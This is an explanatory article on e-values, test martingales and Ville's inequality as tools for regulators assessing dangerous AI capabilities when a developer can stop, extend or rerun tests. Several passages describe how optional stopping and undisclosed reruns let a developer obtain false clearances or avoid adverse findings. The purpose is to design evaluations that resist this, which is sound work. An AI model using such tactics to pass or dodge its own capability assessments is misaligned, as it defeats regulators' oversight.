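# Anytime-valid inference: e-values and confidence sequences for capability assessments a developer can stop or rerun

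## Why stopping and rerunning break ordinary tests

Anytime-valid inference is a family of statistical methods whose error guarantees hold no matter how one decides when to stop collecting data. An ordinary test's guarantee, such as at most 5% false findings, depends on fixing the sample size in advance. The main anytime-valid tools are the e-value, a running score of the evidence against a hypothesis, and the confidence sequence, a series of interval estimates that all contain the true value at once with a stated probability. Much of the work on these methods was aimed at clinical trials and online experiments. They matter for AI because regulators may want to know whether a model can do certain dangerous things, and the company that built the model often helps decide when testing ends and whether it restarts.

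### A capability assessment as a statistical test

Suppose a regulator will permit a model's release only if the model succeeds on fewer than 20% of some class of dangerous tasks. Nobody can run every task in the class, so an assessor runs the model on a sample of 100 and counts the successes. A model with a true success rate of 20% will score 20 on average, but by chance it will sometimes score as low as 13 or as high as 27. The regulator therefore needs a rule for how low the score must be to count as evidence that the true rate is below 20%.

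A hypothesis test supplies such a rule. The null hypothesis, the claim to be rejected, is here that the success rate is 20% or more. Rejecting it clears the model. The p-value is the probability, if the null hypothesis is true, of a result that favors rejection at least as strongly as the one observed, which here means a score at least as low. The calculation assumes a true rate of exactly 20%, because higher rates make low scores even less likely. If the tasks are independent, the probability of scoring 13 or lower out of 100 is then 4.7%, so a score of 13 has a p-value of 0.047. A score of 14 has a p-value of 0.080.

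The level of the test, written α, is the highest probability of a false rejection that the test permits. At the usual 5%, the assessor clears the model on a score of 13 or lower. In *E-values as statistical evidence*, Chugg, Ramdas and Grünwald (2026) identify the property that keeps false rejections within this limit. When the null hypothesis is true, the probability that the p-value is at or below α must be no greater than α, for every α. The problems described below are all failures of this property.

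The assessor can make two kinds of error. A false clearance, or Type I error, is clearing a model whose true success rate is 20% or more; α limits how often this happens. A Type II error is failing to clear a model whose true rate is below that threshold. Power is the probability of avoiding a Type II error, and it depends on how far below the threshold the model is. With 100 tasks and a cut-off of 13, a model with a true rate of 10% is cleared about 88% of the time. At a true rate of 15%, this drops to about 35%, so a developer whose model is below the threshold can easily fail to get clearance and have a legitimate reason to want more tasks.

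The regulator sets the threshold and the level, then makes a decision based on a report. The developer built the model, wants it cleared, and controls access to it and often the testing budget. The assessor, perhaps an outside firm or a team inside the developer, runs the tasks and writes the report. The regulator cannot tell from a report of 13 successes in 100 tasks why testing ended at task 100, or what the developer would have done had the score been 14. The regulator also cannot see an earlier run that nobody disclosed, a problem that calls for disclosure rules more than statistics.

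### Stopping and continuing

Optional stopping means choosing when to end data collection based on the results so far. For example, an assessor plans 500 tasks, but the developer watches the p-value as results come in, and testing ends when it drops below 0.05. Optional continuation means deciding, based on earlier results, to collect another batch of data or run another study. For example, an assessor finishes the planned 100 tasks with a disappointing score of 14, so the developer pays for another 100.

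Shafer (2023), in *Two ways game-theoretic probability can improve data analysis*, traces the term "optional stopping" to Joseph Greenwood, a Duke University mathematician who in 1938 was looking for a way to correct the results of Joseph Rhine's experiments on extra-sensory perception. Rhine's laboratory stopped testing each subject once that subject's success rate looked statistically significant, then combined the scores of successive subjects. "Optional continuation" first appeared in print, in this sense, in Allard Hendriksen's 2017 master's thesis at Leiden, but the practice is much older. Any review that pools several studies of one treatment is likely to include some that researchers ran because the earlier ones looked promising, and Shafer observes that statistical theory long had no good way to handle this.

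The difference between optional stopping and continuation matters in practice to a regulator because optional stopping happens inside a plan that has a last task, while continuation has no natural end. Someone other than the person who made the plan may also decide whether to continue.

### How fast the error grows

Statisticians had tabulated the effect of repeated looks at accumulating data by the end of the 1960s. *Long overdue recognition of Klim McPherson's 1974 article on sequential analysis*, by Gluud and Thorlund in the James Lind Library, recounts that Peter Armitage, McPherson and a colleague published on it in 1969, and that McPherson then reduced the matter to two small tables that clinicians could read. Pocock (1978), in *Size of cancer clinical trials and stopping rules*, gives a fuller set of figures for a two-sided test (one that rejects for a surprising result in either direction)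 repeated at the 5% level at equal intervals as data accumulate. The middle column below shows how often an investigator who does this rejects a true null hypothesis at least once. The right-hand column is for an investigator who instead draws a new, independent sample each time and reports the best result.

| Number of looks or runs | Looks at accumulating data | Best of independent runs |
|---|---|---|
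| 1 | 5% | 5% |
| 2 | 8% | 10% |
| 5 | 14% | 23% |
| 10 | 19% | 40% |
| 20 | 25% | 64% |
| 100 | 37% | 99% |
| No limit | 100% | 100% |

Later simulations agree with the middle column. Skovlund (1998), in *Interim Analyses of Survival Data in Cancer Clinical Trials*, simulated 10,000 trials of two equally good treatments and found that five unadjusted looks produced a false positive in about 14% of them. Patra and Jha (2026), in *Claims, Designs, and Guarantees*, got 37.6% with 100 looks. *CONSORT 2025 explanation and elaboration*, a guideline for reporting randomised trials, gives 19% for five looks, but this appears to be a slip because it matches the entry for ten. A capability test is one-sided, so its exact numbers differ somewhat from Pocock's, though he notes that results are broadly similar for other kinds of data and other patterns of testing.

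The right-hand column comes from simple arithmetic. A 5% test of a model exactly at the threshold gives the correct answer with probability 0.95, so 20 independent tests all give it with probability 0.95 to the power of 20, or about 0.36. That leaves a 64% chance of at least one false clearance. Fourteen runs are enough to make a false clearance more likely than not. *Why, When and How to Adjust Your P Values?* works through the same calculation for a comparison of twenty genes. Reruns on the same tasks would be partly dependent, so they would raise the risk less, but a developer who draws new tasks each time gets close to the full effect.

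Looking repeatedly at one growing sample costs less because successive looks share most of their data. If the result after 90 tasks was unremarkable, the result after 100 probably will be too. It is tempting to infer that the error must level off somewhere, and it doesn't. The p-value depends on how many standard errors the score lies from 20%, and for a model exactly at 20% that distance keeps wandering however long the testing lasts. Each doubling of the sample brings in as much new data as everything before it, which gives the score something like a fresh chance to drift past the line, and there is no limit to the number of doublings. So a developer with unlimited patience will eventually get such a model cleared with certainty. (A model with a true rate of 30% is safer from this. Its score settles well above the line, and most of the risk lies in the early tasks.)

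Unlimited patience is mostly a theoretical concern in cancer trials, where the investigators Pocock surveyed typically analysed their results every four to six months. It is a more practical concern in website experiments, where an experimenter can check the results at any time. *Always Valid Inference* (2015), a paper on such experiments, found error rates more than twice the nominal level at 10,000 observations, a common sample size for them. Automated capability tests are more like website experiments than cancer trials, because a script can update the score after every task, and running another thousand tasks may require little beyond computing time.

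### The extension that never happened

An ordinary p-value can fail even when nobody peeks, stops early or runs a second batch. Grünwald, a statistician at the Dutch research institute CWI and at Leiden University, illustrates this with a story about a clinical trial.

Researchers test a treatment on 50 patients at a 5% significance level and get a p-value of 0.1. Their boss finds this promising and pays for 30 more patients. The researchers now have no valid way to analyze the result with ordinary p-values. They cannot pool all 80 patients and recalculate, and they cannot use the standard formulas for combining two p-values, because those formulas assume that both batches would have been included whatever the first one showed. Grünwald's lecture slides for VVSOR, the Dutch statistical society, explain why in a closely related case, where a second batch follows whenever the first is not significant.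 If the treatment has no effect, the first test alone has a 5% chance of rejecting the null hypothesis, so the chance of rejecting it after the second batch raises the total above 5%.

In the second version of the story, the researchers tell their boss only that the result was "promising but not conclusive", so he proposes testing the extra 30 patients. He calls the extension off when he hears the actual p-value, because he had imagined something nearer 0.05. The p-value is still invalid, even though the researchers planned to test 50 patients and did test 50.

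By definition, a p-value comes out at or below 0.05 no more than 5% of the time when the treatment does nothing. To check this, we have to consider everything that could have happened in the trial. If the first batch had given 0.06, the boss would have extended the trial, and some of those extended trials would have ended below 0.05. They add to the 5% of trials that fall below 0.05 at the first attempt. The 0.1 alone may be no more misleading than it was before, but it comes from a procedure that produces "significant" results too often, so it no longer meets the definition of a p-value.

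The capability test has the same problem. Suppose the assessor plans 50 tasks and clears the model if it succeeds on 5 or fewer. A model with a true success rate of exactly 20%, the threshold, is cleared 4.8% of the time. The developer has privately decided that if the model is not cleared, it will pay for 50 more tasks and ask the assessor to apply the 100-task rule, 13 or fewer successes, to the total. That second chance adds 2.9 percentage points, raising the false clearance rate to 7.7%. If the model succeeds on 5 of the first 50 tasks, the assessor reports 50 tasks planned, 50 tasks run and a p-value of 0.048. Everything in the report is true, but the procedure behind it clears a model at the threshold 7.7% of the time.

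Many people find this absurd, and critics of p-values have said so since about 1960. They argue that the strength of the evidence from fifty tasks can't depend on what the developer intended. *Hypothesis testing with e-values* (2024) illustrates the objection with a dialogue. Bob tosses a coin 10,000 times, as planned, and reports a p-value of 0.04. His boss, Alice, asks what he would have done if the first 5,000 tosses had included more than 4,800 tails. If he would have stopped there, his p-value was wrong. Chugg and colleagues add that what someone would have done is often unknowable, and that the question may not even be meaningful.

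This seems right as a complaint about p-values as a measure of evidence, but it doesn't help the regulator much, because the regulator cares about how often the whole system lets a dangerous model through. If many developers privately intend to extend the test if they need to, some of them will, and the rate of false clearance at the threshold across all of them is 7.7%.

### A plan the regulator can verify

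Medical statisticians dealt with repeated looks at the data by requiring plans. McPherson wanted the trial's protocol to state the number and timing of the looks, and the CONSORT guideline still calls for the protocol to specify how they will be handled. The correction is then not difficult. Pocock calculated that an investigator who plans ten looks can keep the overall error rate at 5% by testing at about 1% each time. This was an early example of a group sequential design, which divides the allowed error among planned looks. Pocock wrote that the only restriction is that the investigator must decide the number of looks in advance.

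Pocock's survey suggests that a written plan does not by itself keep investigators from analysing results early. Of 40 cancer trials whose investigators replied, 34 had specified the number of patients before they began. In 33 the investigators had nonetheless analysed the results while the trial was running, and of the 38 who answered a question about stopping rules, 22 had none. Pocock inferred that the organisers had never meant to be as inflexible as their protocols implied.

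A regulator who relies on an ordinary test therefore needs more than a filed document stating the number of tasks. Grünwald's researchers planned for 50 patients and kept to that plan, but their boss could have changed it and would have done so after a slightly different result. The regulator would have to establish that the developer could not have ended the run early, bought further tasks or ordered another run, whatever the score. An outside assessor who has the model and the full budget from the start, and who reveals nothing until the last task is done, can come fairly close to showing that. A developer that tests its own model on its own computers probably can't, however honest it is, because it would have to prove something about decisions it never had to make.

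## What e-values and test martingales guarantee

An anytime-valid test doesn't need that proof, because its error bound holds even for stopping rules that nobody wrote down. The e-value, the running score behind such a test, is usually explained as the money of someone who bets against the null hypothesis.

### The betting game

The bettor starts with $1 and plays one round per task. If the model fails the task, her money grows by a factor of 1.125. If the model succeeds, she loses half of it. At a true success rate of exactly 20%, her money changes by an average factor of 0.8 × 1.125 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 1 per round, so the game is fair. At a true rate of 30% the average factor is 0.94, and it keeps falling as the rate rises. So whenever the null hypothesis is true, the game is either fair or unfavorable to her. At a true rate of 10% the average factor is 1.06, and she can expect to make money.

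The factors are 0.9/0.8 for a failure and 0.1/0.2 for a success. Each is the probability of that outcome at a 10% success rate divided by its probability at a 20% rate. Many other pairs would also be fair at 20%, and the choice of pair affects how fast the money grows when the null hypothesis is false.

An e-value is a nonnegative statistic whose expected value is at most 1 under the null hypothesis. The null hypothesis here, a success rate of 20% or more, covers many success rates, and the expected value must be at most 1 for each of them. The factor by which a single round multiplies the bettor's money is an e-value, and so is her money after 100 rounds. With 10 successes in 100 tasks, she ends up with 1.125⁹⁰ × 0.5¹⁰, or about 39. With 13 successes, the score that narrowly passed the ordinary test, she ends up with only 3.4.

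The bet is the rule that turns each result into a factor. She may change it from task to task in light of earlier results, but she must fix it before she sees the result it applies to. Her money after t tasks is then a product of t factors, each with an expected value of at most 1 given the earlier results. Given the results so far, her expected money after the next task is therefore at most what she has now. The running e-value is a test martingale if its expected next value always equals its present one, as it does here at a success rate of exactly 20%. At higher success rates the expected next value is lower, which makes it a test supermartingale. The proofs below apply to both.

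### Why the money rarely reaches 20

Suppose the assessor computes one e-value, E, and clears the model if E is at least 1/α, which is 20 at the 5% level. If E reached 20 with a probability above 5%, those outcomes would contribute more than 0.05 × 20 = 1 to its expected value. The other outcomes could not lower that total, because E is never negative. The expected value would then exceed 1, which contradicts the definition of an e-value, so the probability is at most 5%.

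This is Markov's inequality. The general proof uses the quantity that equals 1 when E ≥ 1/α and 0 otherwise. This quantity never exceeds αE, so its expected value, which is the probability that E ≥ 1/α, is at most α times the expected value of E. Since E has expected value at most 1 under the null hypothesis, that probability is at most α.

An assessor who updates the e-value after every task also needs the guarantee to hold when she decides along the way when to stop. It does, because a bettor who quits is in the same position as one who keeps playing but multiplies her money by 1 each round, which is a fair bet. Suppose she follows a stopping rule that uses only information available at the time, and holds her money once the rule tells her to stop. Every round still has an expected factor of at most 1, so her expected money after n tasks is at most 1, for every n. If the rule is certain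 to stop her by some task n, her money when she stops is therefore an e-value. The bound still holds without such a limit, by Fatou's lemma, because her money can't go below zero.

Ville's inequality, the central result for anytime-valid testing, is that the running e-value ever reaches 1/α with probability at most α. To prove it, suppose the bettor quits when her money first reaches 1/α, or at task n if that hasn't happened by then. Her money when she quits is an e-value, so by Markov's inequality the probability that it is at least 1/α is at most α. It is at least 1/α if and only if the running e-value reached 1/α within the first n tasks, so that event also has probability at most α. This holds for every n, and the probability of ever reaching 1/α is the limit of these probabilities as n grows, so it too is at most α.

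An assessor can therefore check the running e-value after every task, without fixing the number of tasks in advance, and clear the model if the e-value ever reaches 20. A model at the capability threshold has at most a 5% chance of being wrongly cleared.

*Game-Theoretic Statistics and Safe Anytime-Valid Inference* (Ramdas, Grünwald and colleagues, 2023) describes Ville's inequality as "quite tight" in practice. The slack comes mainly from overshoot, because money that moves in jumps usually lands above 1/α. In the running example, the bettor's money can pass 20 only on a failed task, so it lands between 20 and 22.5. If she quits on reaching 20, her expected final money in a fair game is exactly 1. All of that expected money comes from the runs that reach 20, since in the others her money dwindles to nothing. The share of runs that reach 20 must therefore be between 1/22.5 and 1/20, or between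 4.4% and 5%.

### E-processes

A sequence of e-values can easily lack this protection. Suppose the assessor records 20 after each task if the ordinary p-value is at most 0.05, and 0 otherwise. At any task number chosen in advance, this is an e-value because it equals 20 at most 5% of the time. But if the assessor keeps testing a model at the threshold until a 20 appears, one eventually will, so the expected value at that stopping time is 20.

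An e-process is a sequence of statistics that is an e-value at every stopping time. The bettor's money is the simplest example. Some null hypotheses are so broad that no single bet against every distribution they allow can make money. Ramdas and colleagues give the example of exchangeability, the hypothesis that the order of the data carries no information. In such cases, the bettor can play a separate game against each distribution, using the same data, and report the smallest resulting fortune. That minimum is an e-process even where no useful test martingale exists. The null hypothesis that a success rate is 20% or more doesn't need this, because a single bet is already fair or unfavourable at every such rate.

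A running e-value can rise or fall. Suppose it is 21 after a model succeeds on 8 of 81 tasks, and four more successes bring it down to 7.7 by task 100. The assessor can still clear the model at the 5% level, because Ville's inequality says that a running e-value has at most a 5% chance of ever reaching 20 if the null hypothesis is true. But the peak of 21 is not an e-value, so the assessor shouldn't report it as one or multiply it by later results.

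### The product rule

Optional continuation works for much the same reason as optional stopping. Let E₁ be the e-value from a first batch of tasks and E₂ the e-value from a second, where E₂ has an expected value of at most 1 given everything that happened before the second batch began. After the first batch, E₁ is known, so the expected value of E₁ × E₂ is at most E₁. Averaged over the first batch's possible results, the expected value of the product is at most the expected value of E₁, which is at most 1, so the product is also an e-value.

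If nobody runs a second batch, we set E₂ to 1, which also meets the condition. The product E₁ × E₂ is then an e-value whatever anyone decides about the second batch, and for whatever reason. The same argument covers a third batch, with E₁ × E₂ in place of E₁.

Multiplying e-values from successive batches solves the problem of Grünwald's researchers, who had a p-value of 0.1 and a boss willing to pay for more patients. In the capability test, 6 successes in 50 tasks give a p-value of 0.10 and an e-value of 2.8. The developer runs another 50 tasks, the model succeeds on 4 of them, and the second e-value is 14. The product is 39, which is enough for clearance at the 5% level. If the developer had stopped after the first batch, 2.8 would still have been a valid e-value. Chugg and colleagues count this flexibility as a main advantage over p-values. They add that a different group can run the second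 batch and design its e-value after studying the first batch.

If the second batch repeats the first 50 tasks on a model that always gives the same answers, the second e-value is certain to be 2.8 again. Its expected value given the past is then 2.8, which violates the condition on E₂, and multiplying it in would count the same evidence twice.

### What an e-value of 20 means

An e-value of 20 means a bettor has multiplied her stake by 20 in a game she could not expect to profit from if the null hypothesis were true. Under the null hypothesis, an e-value of at least 20 has at most a 5% chance of occurring. With the bet used here, it also means the observed results are 20 times as probable at a success rate of 10% as at a rate of 20%. To get the odds that the model is below the threshold, the regulator would have to say how likely that was before the test, so an e-value of 20 does not mean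 those odds are 20 to 1.

*Hypothesis testing with e-values* offers a rough verbal scale, borrowed from Harold Jeffreys's scale for likelihood ratios. Values from about 3 to 10 count as "substantial" evidence, from 10 to 32 as "strong", and above 100 as "decisive". The paper also suggests thinking of an e-value above 10 as similar to a p-value below 0.01. However, a threshold of 10 only limits the error rate to 10%, so a regulator concerned with the rate of false clearances should use a threshold of 1/α, where α is the highest rate it will accept.

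The e-value also depends on the bet. Suppose the bettor had set her factors for an expected success rate of 1% instead of 10%. She would then lose 95% of her money on each success, and 10 successes in 100 tasks would leave her with 0.00002 instead of 39, even though the p-value for the same data is 0.006. A small e-value may therefore simply result from a poor bet, and a regulator should not read it as evidence that the model is dangerous. In an extreme case given by Chugg and colleagues, a bettor who always multiplies her money by 1 has a valid e-value that stays at 1, however false the null hypothesis is.

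### P-values, likelihood ratios and Bayes factors

If E is an e-value, then 1/E is a p-value, because 1/E is at or below α only when E is at or above 1/α, which has probability at most α. This p-value is conservative. An exact p-value falls at or below α with probability exactly α, for every α, but 1/E can do this at even one α only if E takes no values other than 0 and 1/α. In the running example, 10 successes in 100 tasks give a 1/E of 1/39, or about 0.026, while the ordinary p-value is 0.006. With 13 successes, 1/E is 0.29 and the ordinary p-value is 0.047.

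The reverse conversion fails because 1/p is not an e-value. Under the null hypothesis, an exact p-value is spread evenly between 0 and 1, so the expected value of 1/p is infinite. *Hypothesis testing with e-values* explains this with bets. For each level r, a fair bet pays 1/r if the p-value is at or below r, and nothing otherwise. Someone who reports 1/p is claiming the payoff from the best of these bets, chosen after seeing the result.

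To turn a p-value into a valid e-value, an analyst applies a decreasing function with an area of at most 1 under its curve between 0 and 1. The function 1/√p − 1, for example, turns a p-value of 0.01 into an e-value of 9. Converting back gives a p-value of 1/9, or about 0.11, so the round trip loses most of the evidence. Chugg and colleagues recommend designing an e-value for the problem directly.

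A likelihood ratio is the probability of the data under one hypothesis divided by their probability under another. When the null hypothesis is a single distribution p, likelihood ratios against p are the same thing as e-values with an expected value of exactly 1. For any alternative q, the ratio q/p is an e-value because averaging it under p adds up the probabilities in q, which sum to 1. Conversely, if an e-value E has an expected value of exactly 1 under p, then E × p is a probability distribution, and E is its likelihood ratio against p.

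A likelihood ratio is not an e-value if the bettor chooses the alternative after seeing the data it is computed from. With 13 successes in 100 tasks, the best-fitting success rate is 13%. The likelihood ratio for 13% against 20% is 5.5, compared with 3.4 for an alternative of 10% chosen in advance. Statisticians call the ratio that uses the best-fitting rate a generalized likelihood ratio.

A Bayes factor is a likelihood ratio in which the analyst averages each hypothesis over a prior, a set of weights on the success rates it allows. If the null hypothesis is a single distribution and the analyst fixes the alternative's prior in advance, the Bayes factor is an e-value. With a broader null hypothesis, it usually isn't. For example, an analyst might spread the weights evenly from 0 to 20% for the alternative and from 20% to 100% for the null. On the first task, a failure has an average probability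 of 0.9 under the alternative and 0.4 under the null, so the Bayes factor is 2.25. For a success, it is 0.1/0.6, or 0.17. If the model's true success rate is exactly 20%, the expected Bayes factor after one task is 0.8 × 2.25 + 0.2 × 0.17 = 1.83, which exceeds the e-value limit of 1. Putting all the null hypothesis's weight on exactly 20% would fix this. Chugg and colleagues report that, under mild conditions, there is one prior on the null hypothesis that makes the Bayes factor an e-value, and it depends on the prior chosen for the alternative.

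The table summarises the parts of their comparison that matter most for a capability test.

| | P-value | Likelihood ratio of two fixed rates | Bayes factor with priors fixed in advance | E-process |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bounds false rejections at a fixed sample size | Yes | Yes | Not in general | Yes |
| Bounds them at any stopping time | No | Yes | Not in general | Yes |
| Combines batches when earlier results decide whether to continue | No | Yes | Yes, but without an error bound | Yes |
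| Handles a null hypothesis with many distributions | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| Needs an explicit alternative | No | Yes | Yes | No |

### Choosing the level after seeing the data

Researchers often compute a p-value and then report the strictest conventional level it passes, with one asterisk for 5% and two for 1%. Choosing the level after seeing the p-value is not valid with an ordinary test. Work by Grünwald and by Nick Koning, summarised by Chugg and colleagues, shows that choosing the level afterwards is valid with e-values, in a particular sense.

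If a false rejection at level α counts as a loss of 1/α, the loss is 100 at the 1% level and 20 at the 5% level. A test with its level fixed in advance has an expected loss of at most α × 1/α = 1. The new requirement is that the expected loss stay at or below 1 even when somebody picks α after seeing the data.

P-values do not keep the expected loss at or below 1 when the significance level is chosen after seeing the data, even if the only options are 0.01 and 0.05. Suppose a false rejection carries a loss of 100 at the 0.01 level and 20 at the 0.05 level. Under the null hypothesis, an exact p-value has a 1% chance of being at or below 0.01, which contributes 0.01 × 100 = 1 to the expected loss. It has a 4% chance of being between 0.01 and 0.05, which adds 0.04 × 20 = 0.8. The total is 1.8.

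A test based on an e-value E rejects at level α if E is at least 1/α. The loss is 1/α when the test rejects and 0 otherwise, so it never exceeds E, whatever α is chosen, and its expected value is at most 1. An assessor with an e-value of 25 may therefore report a rejection at the 4% level without having chosen that level in advance, which a p-value of 0.04 would not allow. *Hypothesis testing with e-values* also proves the converse that any set of tests meeting the requirement is equivalent to, or weaker than, comparing some e-value with 1/α.

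The same argument applies to decisions with more than two options. In one of the book's examples, scientists with promising trial data can vaccinate only the people at highest risk, or everyone if the vaccine turns out to be extremely effective. If the vaccine is useless, the first choice leads to a loss of 1 and the second to a loss of 10. To keep the expected loss within 0.05, the scientists can require an e-value of 20 for the first and 200 for the second. A regulator could set thresholds for limited and general release in the same way.

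The guarantee bounds an average loss, and the probability of a false clearance can be much higher than the reported level suggests. If the assessor always sets α to 1/E, any e-value above 1 counts as a rejection at some level. For example, an e-value of 1.25 clears the model at the 80% level. A regulator can prevent this by fixing the loosest acceptable level beforehand. If clearance requires an e-value of at least 20, the overall probability of a false clearance is at most 5%, and the assessor can still report a larger e-value as stronger evidence.

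The loss of 1/α is also an assumption. It makes sense if stricter levels go with riskier permissions, as in the vaccine example. But if the developer would release the same model to the same users with a certificate at the 1% or 5% level, a false clearance does the same harm in both cases, and there is little reason to count it as five times worse at 1%.

### E-values as evidence

The case for e-values so far rests on error rates. Chugg and colleagues make the more ambitious claim that an e-value is a good measure of how strong the evidence is. They collect 21 criteria from the frequentist, Bayesian and likelihood traditions and check e-values against each. No single e-value meets them all, but for each criterion there is some e-value that meets it at least partly. Among the measures that can handle a null hypothesis with many distributions, they find that e-values meet the most criteria.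 They warn against treating the list as a scorecard, since the criteria don't carry equal weight. Two of the colleagues, Ramdas and Grünwald, helped develop the methods under review, and all three raise the objections below themselves.

The most practically important objection is that the evidence depends on the analyst's betting rule. Two analysts with the same data and null hypothesis can report e-values of 39 and 0.00002, as above. Chugg and colleagues reply that p-values depend on the choice of test statistic and Bayes factors on the choice of prior. They concede that p-values are in a somewhat better position, because statisticians broadly agree that the best p-value is the one with the most power. Statisticians agree less widely that the best e-value is the one with the highest growth rate, the expected increase in its logarithm per observation. For a regulator, the remedy is to have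 somebody fix the betting rule before the first task.

Another criterion is coherence. The claim "15% or more" includes every rate in "20% or more", so the evidence against the broader claim should never exceed the evidence against the narrower one. E-values can violate this. Suppose the bettor bets against each claim using an alternative of 10%, and the model succeeds on its first task. Her e-value is 0.10/0.15 = 0.67 against the broader claim and 0.10/0.20 = 0.5 against the narrower one. The violation is harmless here because both e-values are below 1, so neither is evidence against its claim. Some e-values avoid the problem, though they can be less powerful.

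Supporters of the likelihood principle have a more fundamental objection, because they hold that evidence should depend only on how probable each hypothesis makes the observed data. E-values come close to meeting this standard, since every e-value is at most as large as some likelihood ratio, but they are defined by an expected value, which involves data that nobody observed. This objection, like the similar one to p-values, matters less to a regulator concerned with the rate of false clearances.

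### Where the methods came from

Jean Ville introduced test martingales in 1939, long before they had that name, in a thesis that criticised Richard von Mises's theory of probability and was not aimed at a problem in statistics. He proved what is now known as Ville's inequality and called it the theorem of gamblers' ruin. In gambling terms, someone who starts with 1 and keeps playing to win the casino's whole capital will rarely succeed.

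Abraham Wald founded sequential analysis in the 1940s using running likelihood ratios, but his tests specified the stopping rule beforehand. In the late 1960s, Herbert Robbins and his colleagues dropped that requirement and developed confidence sequences and tests that can run indefinitely until they reject the null hypothesis. Ramdas and colleagues write that these ideas remained a niche until around 2017, when general methods for null hypotheses containing many distributions began to appear.

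Four papers from 2019 set the current direction. Shafer argued for reporting evidence as the result of a bet. Grünwald, Rianne de Heide and Wouter Koolen defined e-values for broad null hypotheses and emphasised optional continuation. Vladimir Vovk and Ruodu Wang worked out how to combine e-values and convert them to and from p-values. Larry Wasserman, Ramdas and Sivaraman Balakrishnan showed how to construct an e-value whenever one can compute the maximum likelihood under the null hypothesis. The groups used different names for the same object, and according to *Hypothesis testing with e-values*, five of the researchers settled on "e-value" in a video call in 2020. They later found that the name was already used for different quantities in the genetics program BLAST and in studies of unmeasured confounding in epidemiology.

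## Choosing the hypothesis to be rejected

Ville's inequality limits how often an assessor rejects a true null hypothesis, but not how often she fails to reject a false one. This control of Type I error is what frequentists commonly mean when they call a test safe under optional stopping, as *Why optional stopping can be a problem for Bayesians* (2017) points out. A developer can't use early stopping to get a false rejection more than 5% of the time, but can use it to avoid a correct one. Whether the developer benefits from avoiding rejection depends on which hypothesis the regulator chose to test.

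### What a developer gains by stopping early

Suppose the regulator presumes that models are safe. The null hypothesis is then that the success rate is at most 20%, and the assessor has to show that it is higher. Suppose also that the model's true rate is 40%. The assessor bets on 40% against 20%, so her money doubles with each success (0.4/0.2) and shrinks by a quarter with each failure (0.6/0.8). The logarithm of her money grows on average by 0.4 × ln 2 + 0.6 × ln 0.75 = 0.105 per task. To reject the null hypothesis, she needs that logarithm to reach ln 20, or about 3.0, which typically takes about 29 tasks.

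If the model's true success rate is 40%, a developer who ends the test after 10 tasks avoids a finding about 83% of the time. The e-value reaches 20 by then only if the model succeeds on at least 5 of the first 6 tasks or 6 of the first 10, which happens 17% of the time. A developer who can see the running e-value can remove even that risk by stopping as soon as it reaches 10. One success at most doubles the e-value, so it will never reach 20. Stopping this way prevents any finding, yet the test's 5% bound on false findings still holds.

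If the null hypothesis is instead "20% or more", as in the running example, each failure multiplies the money by 1.125 and each success halves it. After 10 tasks the e-value is at most 3.2, even if the model fails them all. No model can be cleared before task 26, so a developer who stops earlier is left with an uncleared model. The developer can still stop when the results look best, but Ville's inequality limits the chance that this clears a model wrongly. A model with a true success rate of 40% is cleared only about three times in a million, however long the testing lasts.

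Like anytime-valid tests, ordinary tests bound only one kind of error in advance. But with a fixed sample of 100 tasks, the regulator can calculate how likely the test is to detect a model with a 40% success rate. Nobody can calculate that probability if the developer can stop the test at will. The regulator should therefore make the dangerous possibility the null hypothesis and leave the developer to provide the evidence to reject it.

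### Three outcomes and a default

An assessor can run both bets on the same tasks. She clears the model if the e-value against "20% or more" reaches 20 first. If the e-value against "below 20%" reaches 20 first, she has shown that the model's true rate is at or above the 20% threshold. If neither has reached 20 when testing ends, the result is undecided. Each bet can use the full 5% allowance because the true rate lies on only one side of the threshold, so only one of the two findings can be wrong. *Three‐sided hypothesis testing* (Goeman, Solari and Stijnen, 2010) uses the same principle to test at once whether a treatment is better than, worse than or equivalent to another.

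Since the developer can avoid a finding that the model exceeds the threshold, the lack of one is not evidence of safety. The second bet can still end hopeless tests early. Chettupalli and Dingari (2026), in *Certifying That an Agent Skill Helps*, built one into an exam for "skills", the instruction files that AI agents load for particular kinds of task. The exam compares an agent's results with and without the skill, and the second bet ends it when the skill looks useless. This can't increase false admissions, because it can only prevent admissions. They found that the second bet needs some distance from the threshold. If it tests only whether the skill improves results at all, it almost never stops the exam of a skill with exactly zero effect, which then runs to its maximum length. They therefore used it to test whether the improvement reaches 5 percentage points.

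The regulator has to announce in advance what happens to an undecided model. Refusing release is the simplest default, but there are milder ones, and drug regulation supplies a precedent. In 2007 an analysis of the diabetes drug rosiglitazone suggested that it raised the odds of a heart attack by 43%. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) responded in 2008 with guidance that put the burden of proof on the makers of new diabetes drugs. Turner (2020), in *FDA's New Guidance for Industry*, explains that the outcome turned on the upper end of the 95% confidence interval for the drug's cardiovascular risk relative to a control treatment:

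- The company had to get the upper end below 1.8, ruling out an 80% increase in risk, before it applied for approval.
- If the upper end was between 1.3 and 1.8, the FDA could approve the drug, but the company would very likely have to run a large trial afterwards to bring it below 1.3.

A company with little data had a wide interval, so a shortage of data counted against the drug.

AI developers have sometimes set themselves a similar default. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 with the company's stricter "ASL-3" safeguards because it could not rule out that the model needed them, though it had not determined that it did. It said it might remove or adjust the safeguards if it later concluded that the model was below the relevant capability threshold. OpenAI's *ChatGPT agent System Card* records a comparable decision in July 2025 to treat that product as "High capability" in biology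 and chemistry and activate the matching safeguards. Both companies were applying their own policies, which they can change, as Anthropic did when it rewrote its policy in February 2026. A regulator's default, by contrast, would have to bind the developer before the first task.

### What the burden of proof costs

A safe model may stay uncleared because there is too little data. With the bet used here, a model with a true success rate of 10% is still uncleared after 100 tasks about 27% of the time.

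This can require much larger trials. In *Current perspectives on cardiovascular outcome trials in diabetes*, Schnell, Rydén and colleagues (2016) found that trials begun under the diabetes guidance enrolled on average more than five times as many patients as earlier ones. The FDA withdrew the guidance in 2020. The agency's replacement draft, *Type 2 Diabetes Mellitus* (2020), notes that none of the completed trials had found an increased risk of ischemic events (those caused by blocked blood flow, such as heart attacks). By then the FDA had also lifted its restrictions on rosiglitazone, and Turner argues that it no longer believed the 2007 analysis.

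The decade of very large trials found evidence of both benefit and harm. One trial showed that the drug empagliflozin reduces cardiovascular deaths, and Schnell and colleagues report that the trial of saxagliptin found a 27% higher rate of hospitalization for heart failure. The companies might well not have run trials of that size unprompted.

The main reply to the objection is that an "undecided" result is not final. Because e-values from successive batches can be multiplied together, the developer of a safe model can run more tasks and add the results to the existing evidence. *Power one sequential tests exist for weakly compact P against Pᶜ* (2026) proves that for a broad class of null hypotheses, including "20% or more", some test is certain to reject the hypothesis eventually if it is false, however close the true rate is to the threshold.

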